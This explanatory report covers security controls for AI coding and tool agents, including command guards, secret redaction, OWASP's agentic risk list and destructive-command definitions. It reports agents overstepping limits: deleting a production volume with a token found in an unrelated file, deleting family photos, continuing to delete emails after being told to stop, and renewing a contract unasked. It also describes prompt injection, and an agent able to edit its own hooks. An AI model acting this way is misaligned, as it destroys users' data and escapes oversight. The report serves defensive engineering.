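# Security starter controls for AI agents: OWASP guidance, blocking destructive commands and redacting secrets

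## Tool-using agents and the controls they start with

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop and reading their results. A chatbot can suggest a fix for a broken program, but an agent can open the files, change a line, run the program and try again if it still fails. This makes agents useful, but it also means that an error or manipulation takes effect on a real machine, where the agent can delete data that has no backup and read files that hold passwords and keys. Teams that adopt agents commonly install two protections first. A command guard is software that checks a proposed command before it runs and allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. A redaction filter looks for secrets (values such as passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to whoever holds them) and replaces them with a marker before passing the text on.

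### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns a final reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a shell command, reading a file or querying an outside service. If the model returns a tool call, the program carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One user request can take hundreds of these rounds. The cycle ends when the model returns a message for the user without another tool call.

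Engineers call the program surrounding the model the harness. The model itself runs nothing. It emits a request and the harness executes it, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*. According to *CAGE* (2026), a paper on certifying agents' decisions, the harness in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code validates the request, checks permissions, dispatches the tool, optionally confines it, and stores a transcript. A control can act at each of these steps without the model's cooperation.

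The context window is the maximum number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) that one call to the model can involve. The term also commonly refers to the text itself, including the user's messages, the files the agent has read and the tool results. Bolin explains that Codex sends the earlier conversation again with every new request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A password that enters the context window at the third step therefore goes to the model's provider again at the fourth step, the fifth and so on, at least until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

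### Why one shell tool is enough

A shell is the program behind a terminal window. It takes typed commands and starts other programs in response. The shell tool in Codex takes only a command, a working folder and a time limit, and returns the command's output. Yet it lets the agent do most of what the user can do at the keyboard, because an operating system normally gives a program the permissions of the account that started it. The agent can read and delete the user's files, install software, contact servers, and use any service to which the user's command-line programs are already logged in. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, says that an agent's reach depends on the security controls in its environment and the credentials and tools it can use. A harness does not by itself guarantee any isolation.

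The shell also overlaps with every narrower tool. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, but the model can also change files with shell commands. Anthropic warns that a check on the editing tools alone will not catch those changes.

### Asking the model and checking the call

The simplest protection is a sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction never to delete anything outside the project folder. Models often comply, but OpenAI warns that "instructions alone are a weak defense." The instruction is only part of the text in the context window, alongside the user's request, the files and the tool results, all of which influence what the model does. According to Bolin, Codex gives each message in its prompt a role that indicates how much weight the content should carry. Enough contrary text can still outweigh an instruction. The rule may also disappear in a long session,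 when the harness summarises the conversation to free space, a step that Anthropic cautions can lose important details.

A hook is a point in the agent's loop where separate software can inspect a tool call or its result and change or stop it. Before Claude Code runs a tool, the harness can pass the details of the call to a user-supplied script. If the script returns a denial, the command does not run, regardless of why the model proposed it. Text that leads the model to ignore a rule has no effect on the script, because the script does not take instructions from the conversation. It compares the proposed call with its own conditions and gives the same result for the same call every time.

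Claude Code also allows hooks that ask a second language model to decide, so the check again depends on judgment, which can be wrong. OpenAI classes a reviewing model as an advisory check and holds that an advisory check should never be the sole protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Claude Code keeps hook definitions in ordinary settings files, some of them inside the project folder, so an agent that can edit those files could in principle change the hooks that restrict it. Organisations can instead define hooks in centrally managed settings, which user and project settings cannot switch off.

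### One request, six places to act

When a developer types "find out why the payment test fails" into Claude Code, the request passes through several points, and Anthropic's *Hooks reference* documents what a hook can do at each one. Other products differ in the details, but the points exist because of how the agent loop works.

If a developer pastes an access key into a message to Claude Code, a hook can block the message but cannot edit the key out. Even if the message is blocked, the key can remain on disk in the local transcript and the prompt history. Hooks that watch tool calls also don't fire for files that the developer mentions with an @ sign, because by default Claude Code inserts their contents while it builds the prompt, without a tool call.

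The agent then reads the test and a configuration file beside it that contains the payment provider's key. One hook runs before each tool call and another runs after each successful call. The hook before the read receives the file's full path and can block the read. The hook after the read can replace the file's contents before the model sees them, and the redaction filter mainly runs there. The model gets the configuration file with a marker in place of the key, which is usually enough to find a bug.

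The agent next proposes a command. For example, it may suspect stale data and want to empty a database table before rerunning the test. The command guard runs at the hook before the call and can return allow, ask or deny. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* lists blocking dangerous shell commands first among the uses for this hook. If the call is denied, the model receives the reason and can look for another way to do its task. If several hooks disagree, the strictest decision applies, and a hook that returns no decision leaves the normal permission check in force. The same hook can rewrite the contents of a call, so the redaction filter can also run here to remove secrets, such as a key that the agent is about to write into a file or send to a service.

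The test fails and prints the request it sent to the payment provider, including the key. If the command had succeeded, a hook could have replaced the output with a cleaned version. Even then, the command would already have had its effects, and monitoring data would hold the original text because Claude Code records it before the hook runs. But a failing test exits with an error code, so Claude Code treats it as a failed tool call and runs a different hook. According to Anthropic, that hook can add a note for the model. It has no field for replacing the error text. A redaction filter that runs only on successful calls will therefore miss the output this developer asked about. A team could avoid this with a hook that rewrites the command before it runs, so that its output passes through the filter before reaching the harness.

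The agent may then quote the key in its final answer. A hook can replace the key in the text shown on the screen, but the transcript and the model's context keep the original. If the hook fails, the original also appears on the screen.

Claude Code saves a transcript of each session as unencrypted text, by default for 30 days, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. Anthropic states that if a tool reads a file of passwords or a command prints a password, it ends up in the transcript. The company suggests keeping transcripts for a shorter time, turning them off, or denying the agent access to credential files. Only denying access also keeps the secret from the model.

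### Three sources of harm

A guard may face a harmful command because the agent made a mistake while pursuing a legitimate goal. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that assumes a shared resource is reserved for testing. In the payment case, the table the agent tries to empty would belong to the whole team. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats such destructive side effects as failures of execution, separate from attacks, and cites a 2024 test called ToolEmu in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. The models tested are several generations old, so that figure is a poor guide to current rates, but this type of failure still occurs.

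The second source is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but text in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) attributes the underlying failure to the agent treating content returned by a tool as a trusted instruction. Emails, web pages and documents can carry injections. So can the descriptions that outside services publish for their tools, since, as *CAGE* points out, these become part of the agent's context. An important difference from a mistake, for defence, is that a person chose the harmful action and can reword the text and try again.

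An agent can also exceed its authorised scope while pursuing its task, even with no attacker and no misunderstanding of the facts. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue, though nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark for this behaviour, lists situations that trigger it, including instructions with unclear scope, conflicting goals with no order of priority, and urgent matters close to the assigned material. The benchmark counts a step outside the authorisation as a violation even if it causes no direct harm. Its triggers also include injections, so the categories overlap in practice, and it seems cleanest to sort cases by what caused the action.

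Anthropic adds a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, as a further cause, and recommends blocking the action for every cause on its list. This is sensible, because a hook receives the command, which can be checked without establishing why the model proposed it. Blocking works when the command is recognisably destructive, whether a mistake or an injection produced it. It works much less well for the invoice agent, whose payment may go to an approved vendor for a permitted amount, so that nothing in the call looks wrong. Giving the agent less authority helps in that case. This is similar to what OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, calls least agency, which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs.

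### What a starter control promises

A starter control is a simple protection that a team can switch on before it has analysed the threats to its own system. The command guard and the redaction filter are the usual examples. A starter control should take little work to write and little time to run, as these do. The sample guard in Anthropic's documentation is a script of about a dozen lines. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that the company's policy engine, which intercepts each action before execution, adds less than a tenth of a millisecond in 99% of cases. A starter control should also be general. Hardly any team wants an agent to wipe the user's home folder, so nearly all teams can use the same rule to block it.

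A starter control should also be on by default because, as Microsoft puts it, "Optional security tends to go unadopted." Hooks in Claude Code don't meet this standard on their own, since somebody has to write or install the guard. The guard becomes a default when an administrator sets it for everyone.

A starter control is not guaranteed to contain a determined attacker. The sample guard checks for only one spelling of one deletion command, so the same deletion written another way will pass. If a guard script crashes, Claude Code usually displays an error notice and runs the command anyway. A guard that checks only Bash, the usual shell on Linux, does not run when the agent uses PowerShell on Windows. Anthropic advises users to put hard prohibitions in Claude Code's permission rules because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is only best-effort.

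These gaps probably matter less for honest mistakes, since an agent has no reason to disguise a mistaken command and will tend to write it in the common form. An attacker who injects instructions can choose another form, so stopping the attack takes limits that apply whatever the command looks like. Examples are a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files and networks a program can reach, and a human decision before the action completes. A starter control lets a team postpone working out where to place those limits. For that analysis, OpenAI advises teams to trace the path from untrusted input to a consequential effect and find the independent boundary that would limit the effect.

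## What OWASP's agentic guidance recommends and how it becomes rules

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project uses the same format for AI systems. On 9 December 2025 OWASP (2025) published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which names ten ways an agent can cause harm and suggests measures against them. Microsoft and OpenAI refer to it in their own guidance. Before a command guard can apply a recommendation, someone has to turn it into a condition that software can check against a proposed tool call.

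### How OWASP made the list

The work took more than a year and drew on over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers, according to OWASP's press release (2025). An expert board with members from NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute also evaluated the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) lists further board members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and Oracle. Several contributors have a commercial interest because they sell security products for agents, but the size of the review probably limits any one contributor's influence.

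Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, link six of the ten risks to a named incident or demonstration. They name none for identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. Neither their post nor the press release explains how OWASP ordered the risks, so tool misuse, in second place, may not happen more often than memory poisoning, in sixth.

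### Least agency and least privilege

Least privilege, an old principle in computer security, means giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. OWASP's principle of least agency applies the same idea to autonomy. WorkOS, which sells login and identity software, explains that least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency limits how freely it can act on that access without checking back.

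An agent can have the right permissions and still have too much freedom to use them. Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* mentions a customer service bot that can issue refunds. The bot needs that permission to do its job, but suppose it can refund any amount to any number of customers without approval. If it misreads the returns policy or follows an instruction planted in a customer's message, it could issue hundreds of refunds overnight. Least agency means keeping the permission but limiting its use, for example with a cap on each refund and a human review after every ten.

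WorkOS illustrates least agency with an agent that answers support tickets but has credentials that let it delete a database. That agent already violates least privilege, because its job never required the permission. Excess privilege and excess agency often occur together. An administrator can fix the first by removing a permission, but the second requires limits on how often the agent acts, how much it does and in what order, and points where someone other than the agent decides.

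OpenAI's concept of "maximum completed effect" makes these limits easier to compare. It means the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is necessary. Without limits, the refund bot could pay out all the money in the refund account. With a cap of £50 per refund and a review after every ten refunds, it could pay out at most £500 before a review.

### The ten risks

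The table condenses the short definitions of the ten risks in *Agentic Security*, a presentation by the list's co-lead (Sotiropoulos, 2026). OWASP does not sort the risks by starter control, so the last column is inferred from what each control inspects. The command guard checks proposed commands, and the redaction filter checks text that may contain secrets.

| Code | Risk | What happens | Starter controls |
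|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent is trying to do | Neither prevents it; both can limit the effects |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in a harmful way | Command guard; redaction filter if secrets leave |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or authority it should not have | Redaction filter |
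| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or agent brings in malicious behaviour | Neither |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Command guard |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory affects later tasks | Neither |
| ASI07 | Insecure communication between agents | Somebody forges, alters or replays messages | Neither |
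| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Neither |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts a misleading agent and approves a harmful action | Neither |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Command guard, for some effects |

The categories describe causes as well as effects, so a destructive command can fall under more than one. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify an incident involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant, as tool misuse, and a database deletion by Replit's coding agent as rogue agents. A shell command that results from an injection would also fit the definition of unexpected code execution. The distinction matters little for a command guard, which inspects the command and not its cause. The codes are still useful when an auditor wants to know why a rule exists.

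### Eight measures against tool misuse

Tool misuse happens when an agent stays within its permissions but uses a tool unsafely. It can result from prompt injection, misalignment or an ambiguous instruction. OWASP recommends eight measures against it. Velida quotes them and applies them to his own project, an agent that answers questions about his health data.

The first measure is a profile for each tool that sets what data it can reach, how often the agent may call it and which outside addresses it can contact. OWASP's examples include read-only database queries and an email summariser that cannot send or delete messages. All twelve of Velida's tools only read data. He also limits date ranges to 365 days and pages of results to 50 records. These limits are included in the tools' descriptions for the model, but the code enforces them whether or not the model follows them.

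The second measure is to authenticate every tool call and require a person to confirm high-impact or destructive actions. Before confirming, the person should see the agent's plan or a preview of the changes. The third is to run tools and code in a sandbox that can contact only approved destinations.

The fourth measure is the closest to a command guard. OWASP advises teams to treat the model's output as untrusted and to use a policy enforcement point, which is software that checks the intent and arguments of each call before it runs. Velida has no such central check. Each of his tools validates its own input, which he considers adequate for twelve read-only tools. He recommends a central check for an agent that can write to a database, because otherwise every tool developer has to remember to add the validation.

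The fifth measure is a budget for cost, tokens or number of calls, with automatic throttling or loss of access when the agent exceeds it. The sixth is credentials that belong to a single user session and expire immediately after use. The seventh addresses tools with similar names. The agent should identify each tool by its full name and a fixed version, and the system should refuse the call if the name is ambiguous. The eighth is an unalterable log of every tool call, with monitoring for unusual sequences such as a database read followed by a transfer to an outside address.

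### Identity abuse and code execution

In identity and privilege abuse, an agent acts with more authority than it should have. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a service that stores code. When the assistant hands a task to a second agent with fewer rights, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then use it to delete a private repository or make the repository public. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses authority that the person making the request does not have. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes a variant with only one agent, which keeps a credential in memory that is misused in a later session.

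In *Preventing Identity and Privilege Abuse in AI Agents*, Velida describes agents that log in with the same account as the application that contains them. If that application can change a database, the agent can too, and an attacker who takes over the agent can reach everything the application can. He recommends giving the agent its own identity, which also helps an investigator tell which changes the agent made.

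Sotiropoulos recommends tokens that work only within one workflow, and continuous authorisation, in which the system rechecks permission as the work proceeds instead of relying on a single decision at the start. Without these measures, an access token tends to cover every action within its scope until it expires, including actions nobody foresaw when issuing it.

Unexpected code execution occurs when an agent writes or runs unsafe code as part of a task. Sotiropoulos gives the example of Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent. It visited an attacker's web page, and text on the page led it to run the attacker's code. The agent was running in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine, but configuration errors let the code escape to the host system.

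He recommends sandboxing, narrow tool permissions and approval for each action, but he gives them in one list for all ten risks, so they are less specific than the eight measures for tool misuse. They are also hard to apply to a coding agent, because running code is a normal part of its work. A rule against all code execution would stop the attack but also keep the agent from doing its job. Protection therefore depends more on the sandbox, which failed in the Auto-GPT case.

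### Destructive actions and exposed credentials

OWASP recommends that a person confirm destructive actions, such as delete, transfer and publish, but its eight measures do not include a test for separating a dangerous deletion from a routine one. A coding agent may delete temporary files many times a day, and a person who must confirm every deletion will probably stop reading the requests. A preview is not always possible either, since many shell commands cannot show their effects without running.

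Even an attentive person may approve the wrong thing, and OWASP lists this as a separate risk, human-agent trust exploitation. In Sotiropoulos's example, a finance operator approves a fraudulent payment because the agent, relying on a false entry in its memory, says the payment meets company policy. A preview that software generates from the actual change gives the operator better evidence than the agent's description.

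The eight measures do not include backups or recovery, which determine whether anyone can reverse a mistaken approval. OpenAI, by contrast, advises organisations to define an enforced limit, a required approval and a recovery path for each kind of consequential action.

On credentials, the measures mostly concern how long a credential works and what it can reach. A token that expires after one use is little help to someone who finds it in a transcript an hour later. But many configuration files hold passwords that stay valid for months, and none of the eight measures deals with secrets that appear in files the agent reads or in command output. The redaction filter's main task is to handle those secrets.

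The logging measure could even make the problem worse, because an unalterable log of every tool call and its parameters permanently keeps any password in those parameters. Velida sees a similar conflict with privacy in his project, where a full log of parameters could contain health information. OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content in the records that teams keep. With an unalterable log, a team would have to do this before writing each entry.

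Redaction fits more clearly in OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), which ranks Sensitive Information Disclosure second in its 2025 edition. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* points out that many agents are LLM applications at their core and have the same risks. A team that consults only the agentic list could easily install a command guard but overlook a redaction filter.

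### OWASP's additions in 2026

OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of the LLM list on 2 September 2026. The 2025 edition reflected what practitioners were seeing. For the new one, the project also tested the experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents and refined its priorities accordingly. Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who sat on the agentic list's review board, says expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly on this risk.

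This is better evidence for limiting agents than expert opinion alone, but it is hard to judge how much better, because the announcement does not give the number of incidents in each category or how much they counted in the ranking. Incident records also over-represent events that somebody noticed and reported. For example, a developer who loses an afternoon's work to a mistaken deletion probably doesn't report it.

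OWASP also announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can act through them while an agent runs. A guard script written for Claude Code relies on that product's own event names and response format, so a team that also uses another agent may have to rewrite it. With a common standard, the team could enforce one policy on every platform that supports the standard, so the benefit depends on how many platforms adopt it.

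Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. Microsoft defines eight points at which a policy can check an agent:

- when the agent starts up and when it shuts down
- when it receives input from the user and when it produces its final output
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call

At each point the policy can allow the action, warn, deny it or escalate it, and it can also redact text. A command guard would run before the tool call. A redaction filter could run after the tool call and again before the model call, where the policy can inspect everything the model is about to receive. On platforms that support it, this second check could catch secrets that enter the context without a tool call, such as when a Claude Code user mentions a file with an @ sign. The specification's default is to fail closed, so a fault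 in the policy stops the action, whereas Claude Code usually lets the action proceed when a guard script crashes.

A policy under Microsoft's specification can also take the agent's history into account. For example, an agent may have a token for posting messages on Slack. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but the same permission becomes dangerous after the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control can check only whether the token permits posting. A policy can also consider what the agent has read, but only if the program running the agent supplies that information.

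### How OpenAI's guidance compares

OpenAI's enterprise guidance, like OWASP's, recommends narrow authority, short-lived credentials and approval for consequential actions. But OWASP organises its advice around what can go wrong, while OpenAI starts with the authorised task. OpenAI's approach is therefore more useful for a case like the invoice agent, which attempted a renewal outside its assigned task.

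OpenAI is also more specific about secrets, recommending that organisations store long-lived credentials securely and use them outside the agent's context window. A credential manager or similar service can issue short-lived tokens for particular resources. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a token that another service already holds, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A team responding to an incident therefore has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

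The frameworks OpenAI cites include NIST's work on zero trust, an approach in which a system verifies each request instead of trusting a device or user just for being inside the company network. For agents in particular, OpenAI cites NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and a summary of responses to a NIST centre's questions about agent security. Such a summary can show where respondents agree, but it does not give a team requirements to test against.

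### Three ready-made policies

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit comes with three starter sets of rules, called policy packs, that a team can load and then adapt. There is one each for healthcare, financial services and general software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies. Microsoft's *OWASP ASI Policy Mapping* lists 49 rules in the packs and links each to one or more of OWASP's ten risks.

All three packs refuse every action that no rule permits, and they cap tool calls at 15 for healthcare, 20 for financial services and 30 for SaaS. Microsoft describes the default refusal as enforcing least agency, but it arguably has more to do with least privilege, since it determines which actions are available at all. The cap fits least agency better, because it restricts how much the agent can do with the actions it has. It helps against runaway loops and harm that builds up over many calls, as with the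 refunds, but it doesn't prevent a single call from deleting a database.

All three packs block shell execution. The financial and SaaS packs also block destructive operations, and the SaaS pack has a rule against changing databases. The healthcare pack has a rule against deleting files. All three packs have rules against accessing credentials and including them in the agent's output. Judging by its name, `asi03-block-credentials-in-output` blocks the whole output instead of redacting the secret. That would be safe, but the user would lose the rest of the answer.

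These settings suit an agent that looks up records and drafts replies. A coding agent could hardly work under them, since it needs a shell and may make hundreds of tool calls for one request. A team adapting a pack for coding would have to give up two of its strictest restrictions by permitting the shell and raising the cap on tool calls.

Microsoft leaves four of the ten risks mainly to other parts of the toolkit: supply chain vulnerabilities, insecure communication between agents, human-agent trust exploitation and rogue agents. Rules for these risks need information about the running system that not every platform provides. For example, a rule can check whether a message came from another agent only if the message carries proof of its origin. The toolkit relies instead on approval workflows, isolation and a secure protocol for messages between agents.

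### One rule from risk to verdict

Suppose a software company runs a support agent under the SaaS pack, and the agent has a legitimate tool for managing customer accounts. The risk is tool misuse (ASI02). OWASP recommends that a person confirm destructive actions such as deletion. The corresponding rule in the pack is `asi02-block-destructive-operations`.

Suppose a manager asks the agent to tidy up the customer list, and the agent proposes to delete 200 accounts. The toolkit's policy engine intercepts the call before the tool runs and checks it against the rules. If the call matches the destructive operations rule, the engine denies it, and the agent has to find another way to do the task or report that it cannot. The pack is stricter here than OWASP, which would allow the deletion after a person confirmed it. A company that regularly closes accounts would probably want to change the rule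 so that these requests go to a person.

The destructive operations rule may miss a call that does not look like a deletion. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests in ordinary language, such as an instruction to clean up old items. An attacker who misleads the agent into treating valid records as old can get them deleted without the word "delete" appearing in the call. If the destructive operations rule misses the call, the default refusal still blocks the tool unless another rule permits it. But if the team has permitted the tool because the agent needs it every day, the deletion goes ahead.

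Some rules are much easier to write exactly, such as one that stops an email agent from writing to anyone outside the company. Microsoft uses this example to demonstrate its Agent Control Specification, which the next version of the toolkit will use for its policies. A short configuration file sets the policy to run before a tool call and specifies where to find the call's arguments. The policy checks the recipient's address and denies the call if it is external. The same file produces the same verdict in programs written in different languages. This rule is easier to write because an address normally shows whether the recipient belongs to the company, while a call to an account tool doesn't necessarily show whether it will destroy anything.

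### Mapped to all ten risks

Microsoft described the toolkit at release as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks, and named a component for each. A buyer might conclude that a product mapped to all ten risks protects an agent against them.

That would first require the ten risks to cover everything the agent might do wrong. OWASP chose the risks it considered most critical, so the list leaves others out. Akto warns that none of OWASP's lists is a complete checklist or a guarantee that an agent is secure, and advises teams to choose controls based on what their own system can do.

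The buyer would also have to treat the list as a standard that a product can pass or fail, but the eight measures for tool misuse describe good practice without defining how much is enough. Velida, for example, counts five of them as fully in place in his project and three as partial. The five evidently include sandboxing, although he considers a full sandbox unnecessary for his agent and restricts its outgoing connections instead. They also include temporary credentials, although every request to his data service carries a standing subscription key. His choices seem reasonable for a small project that only reads data, but a stricter assessor could give the same system a lower score.

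A link between a rule and a risk is also little evidence of how much the rule catches. Microsoft's mapping names the rules but not their conditions, so a rule that searches for one suspicious phrase would look the same in the table as one that uses a carefully tested detector. The mapping lists twelve rules for the four risks that Microsoft leaves mainly to other layers, including one about urgent pretexts and one about links to fraudulent sites, yet its coverage table does not credit the packs with directly mitigating those risks. The toolkit's more than 9,500 tests do not establish how much the rules catch either, since software tests normally check that a rule works as its author intended, and the author may have overlooked a form of the attack.

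Finally, the rules have to be active and applied to the relevant calls. If a team switched off a rule that interfered with its work, or connected a new tool that bypassed the policy engine, the mapping would still show all ten risks as covered.

Microsoft does not promise that the toolkit gives complete protection, and says in the announcement that several layers of security and continued monitoring remain essential. It offers the mapping as a reference for security audits, and the mapping is useful for that purpose. For example, an auditor can see that the packs do not directly address forged messages between agents, and ask what else the company being audited has in place.

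They can also point out that the starter packs refuse by default any action that no rule permits, so an incomplete set of prohibitions does less damage than it would in a denylist, which lets through any action its rules don't recognise. This is a good reply for an agent with a dozen narrow tools that each do one predictable thing. It is much weaker for an agent with a shell, because permission to use the shell allows thousands of different actions. The default refusal then no longer separates harmless commands from harmful ones, so the team needs a rule that can recognise a destructive command.

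## What makes a command destructive

Deletion is too simple a test for whether a command is destructive. It would include a coding agent's routine removal of temporary files and leave out commands that do the same damage without deleting anything. For example, an agent that overwrites a report with an empty file destroys the report's contents, even though the file still exists.

A better definition of a destructive command is based on whether anyone can undo its effects, how far they reach, and whether someone with the authority to approve the command did so.

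### Undo, reach and authority

A team can undo a command's effect if a good copy survives and someone can restore it before the loss does much harm. Whether that is possible can depend on how the command is sent. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, lets customers delete a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's data. According to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a deletion from the web dashboard took effect after 48 hours, and the customer could cancel it before then. Until late April 2026, the same deletion through Railway's API, the interface for other programs, took effect immediately.

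Reach is the amount of data, including backups, and the number of people that a command affects. A command that deletes only backups leaves every live record in place, but it should also count as destructive because it can make a later loss of those records permanent.

Authorisation means that someone entitled to give up the data has agreed to lose it and knows roughly what will be lost. General permission to work on a system is not enough. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an investor, Nick Davidov, who let Anthropic's Claude Cowork tidy his wife's desktop, with permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. People can also withdraw permission. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an agent on a small trial inbox, where it worked as intended, and then on her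 real one. In the real inbox, it deleted and archived hundreds of emails even though she told it to stop.

A command is destructive if it would delete, overwrite or disable something that people still need and cannot readily restore. A guard should stop a destructive command unless someone entitled to accept the loss has done so. An authorised command is still destructive, even when it is entirely proper, as when a company erases a customer's records at the customer's request.

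A command can be destructive even if it works exactly as its author intended, as when it erases a company's only copy of its accounts. "Destructive" differs from "risky", which describes how likely a command is to cause harm. Installing an unfamiliar software package is risky because the package may contain malicious code, but most such installations destroy nothing.

An unauthorised command need not be destructive either. OpenAI's invoice agent would have committed its company to a contract but deleted nothing.

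Leaks are harder to separate from destructive commands. Once an agent has copied a customer database to an outside address, the company cannot take the copy back, so a test based only on reversibility would classify the leak as destructive. But the company still has its data. This matters in practice because a backup can repair a deletion but not a leak.

### Six ordinary cases

Most developers use Git to record versions of their code. A commit is a saved version, and a branch is a separate line of work. A force-push replaces the server's copy of a branch with the developer's copy, even if the server's copy has commits that the developer's lacks. Dropping a database table deletes the table and its contents.

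| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Reach | Destructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder of downloaded dependencies | Yes, by downloading them again | One machine, for a few minutes | No |
| Discard uncommitted work in Git | Usually not | One person's recent work | Yes |
| Force-push to one's own branch | Usually, from the local history | One person | Usually not |
| Force-push to a shared branch | Only if someone still has the lost commits | The whole team | Yes |
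| Drop a table in a test database | Yes, by rebuilding it from a script | One round of tests | No |
| Drop a table in a production database | Only from a backup, which may lack the newest records | Everyone who uses the service | Yes |

If a command deletes a project's dependencies, the outside packages it uses, a package manager can normally fetch them again using the file that lists them. The deletion is destructive if somebody has edited the packages by hand, because those edits exist nowhere else.

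Discarding uncommitted work affects much less data than dropping a production table, but the work often can't be recovered, because Git can't restore changes that were never staged or committed. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, counts three such reports on Claude Code's public issue tracker between 25 April and 8 May 2026. These are users' own reports, and users may blame the agent for a loss that another program caused.

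How destructive a force-push is depends largely on whose commits it removes. A developer who overwrites their own earlier work can normally find it in Git's local history for some weeks. If the commits were a colleague's, the developer's machine may never have had a copy. The colleague probably still has one, but someone has to notice the commits are missing before they can be restored.

The two database cases use the same command, and only the database differs. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a product that labels every change to a database's structure as additive, widening, data or destructive. Software can read these labels, so a guard could use them. But they describe the type of operation, so dropping a test table would presumably get the same label as dropping a production table.

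### One text, two outcomes

Many commands take the folder, database or account they act on from their surroundings instead of naming it. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, a first-hand account, traces the wipe to a settings file that held the address of the production database. The agent was working in the folder with that file and picked up the address automatically. Without the file, the same command would have acted on a local database and done no damage. Madden cites a case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables, again because the settings pointed to the production database.

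A command can act on a different target from the one it appears to name. In most shells, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home folder. Docker describes a report from November 2025 in which Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named with a single tilde. When the agent later tried to remove that folder, the shell replaced the tilde with the path to the home folder before running the deletion. If the name had been in quotation marks, the command would have removed the stray folder instead. Docker sells isolation software, so it has an interest in such stories, but anyone can check that shells behave this way.

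A script can hide the target further. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear up temporary files. Claude tested whether the script would refuse to delete dangerous locations, including his home folder, and the check correctly recognised them. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable name that held the home folder's location, and so deleted the folder. Someone reading the cleanup line would presumably have seen only the variable name, not the folder's location. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other sources.

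The incidents below add credentials and backups to the list of things that a command's text can leave out.

### PocketOS: one call to the hosting provider

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the loss of the company's production data to 24 April 2026. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane.

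The agent, a coding product called Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it encountered a mismatched credential, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway's API. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, according to Crane, who then restored the service from a three-month-old backup.

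Crane wrote his post before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered it, and Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all of it back. The incident still did harm in the meantime, because rental customers arrived to collect cars on the Saturday morning and the businesses had no record of their bookings.

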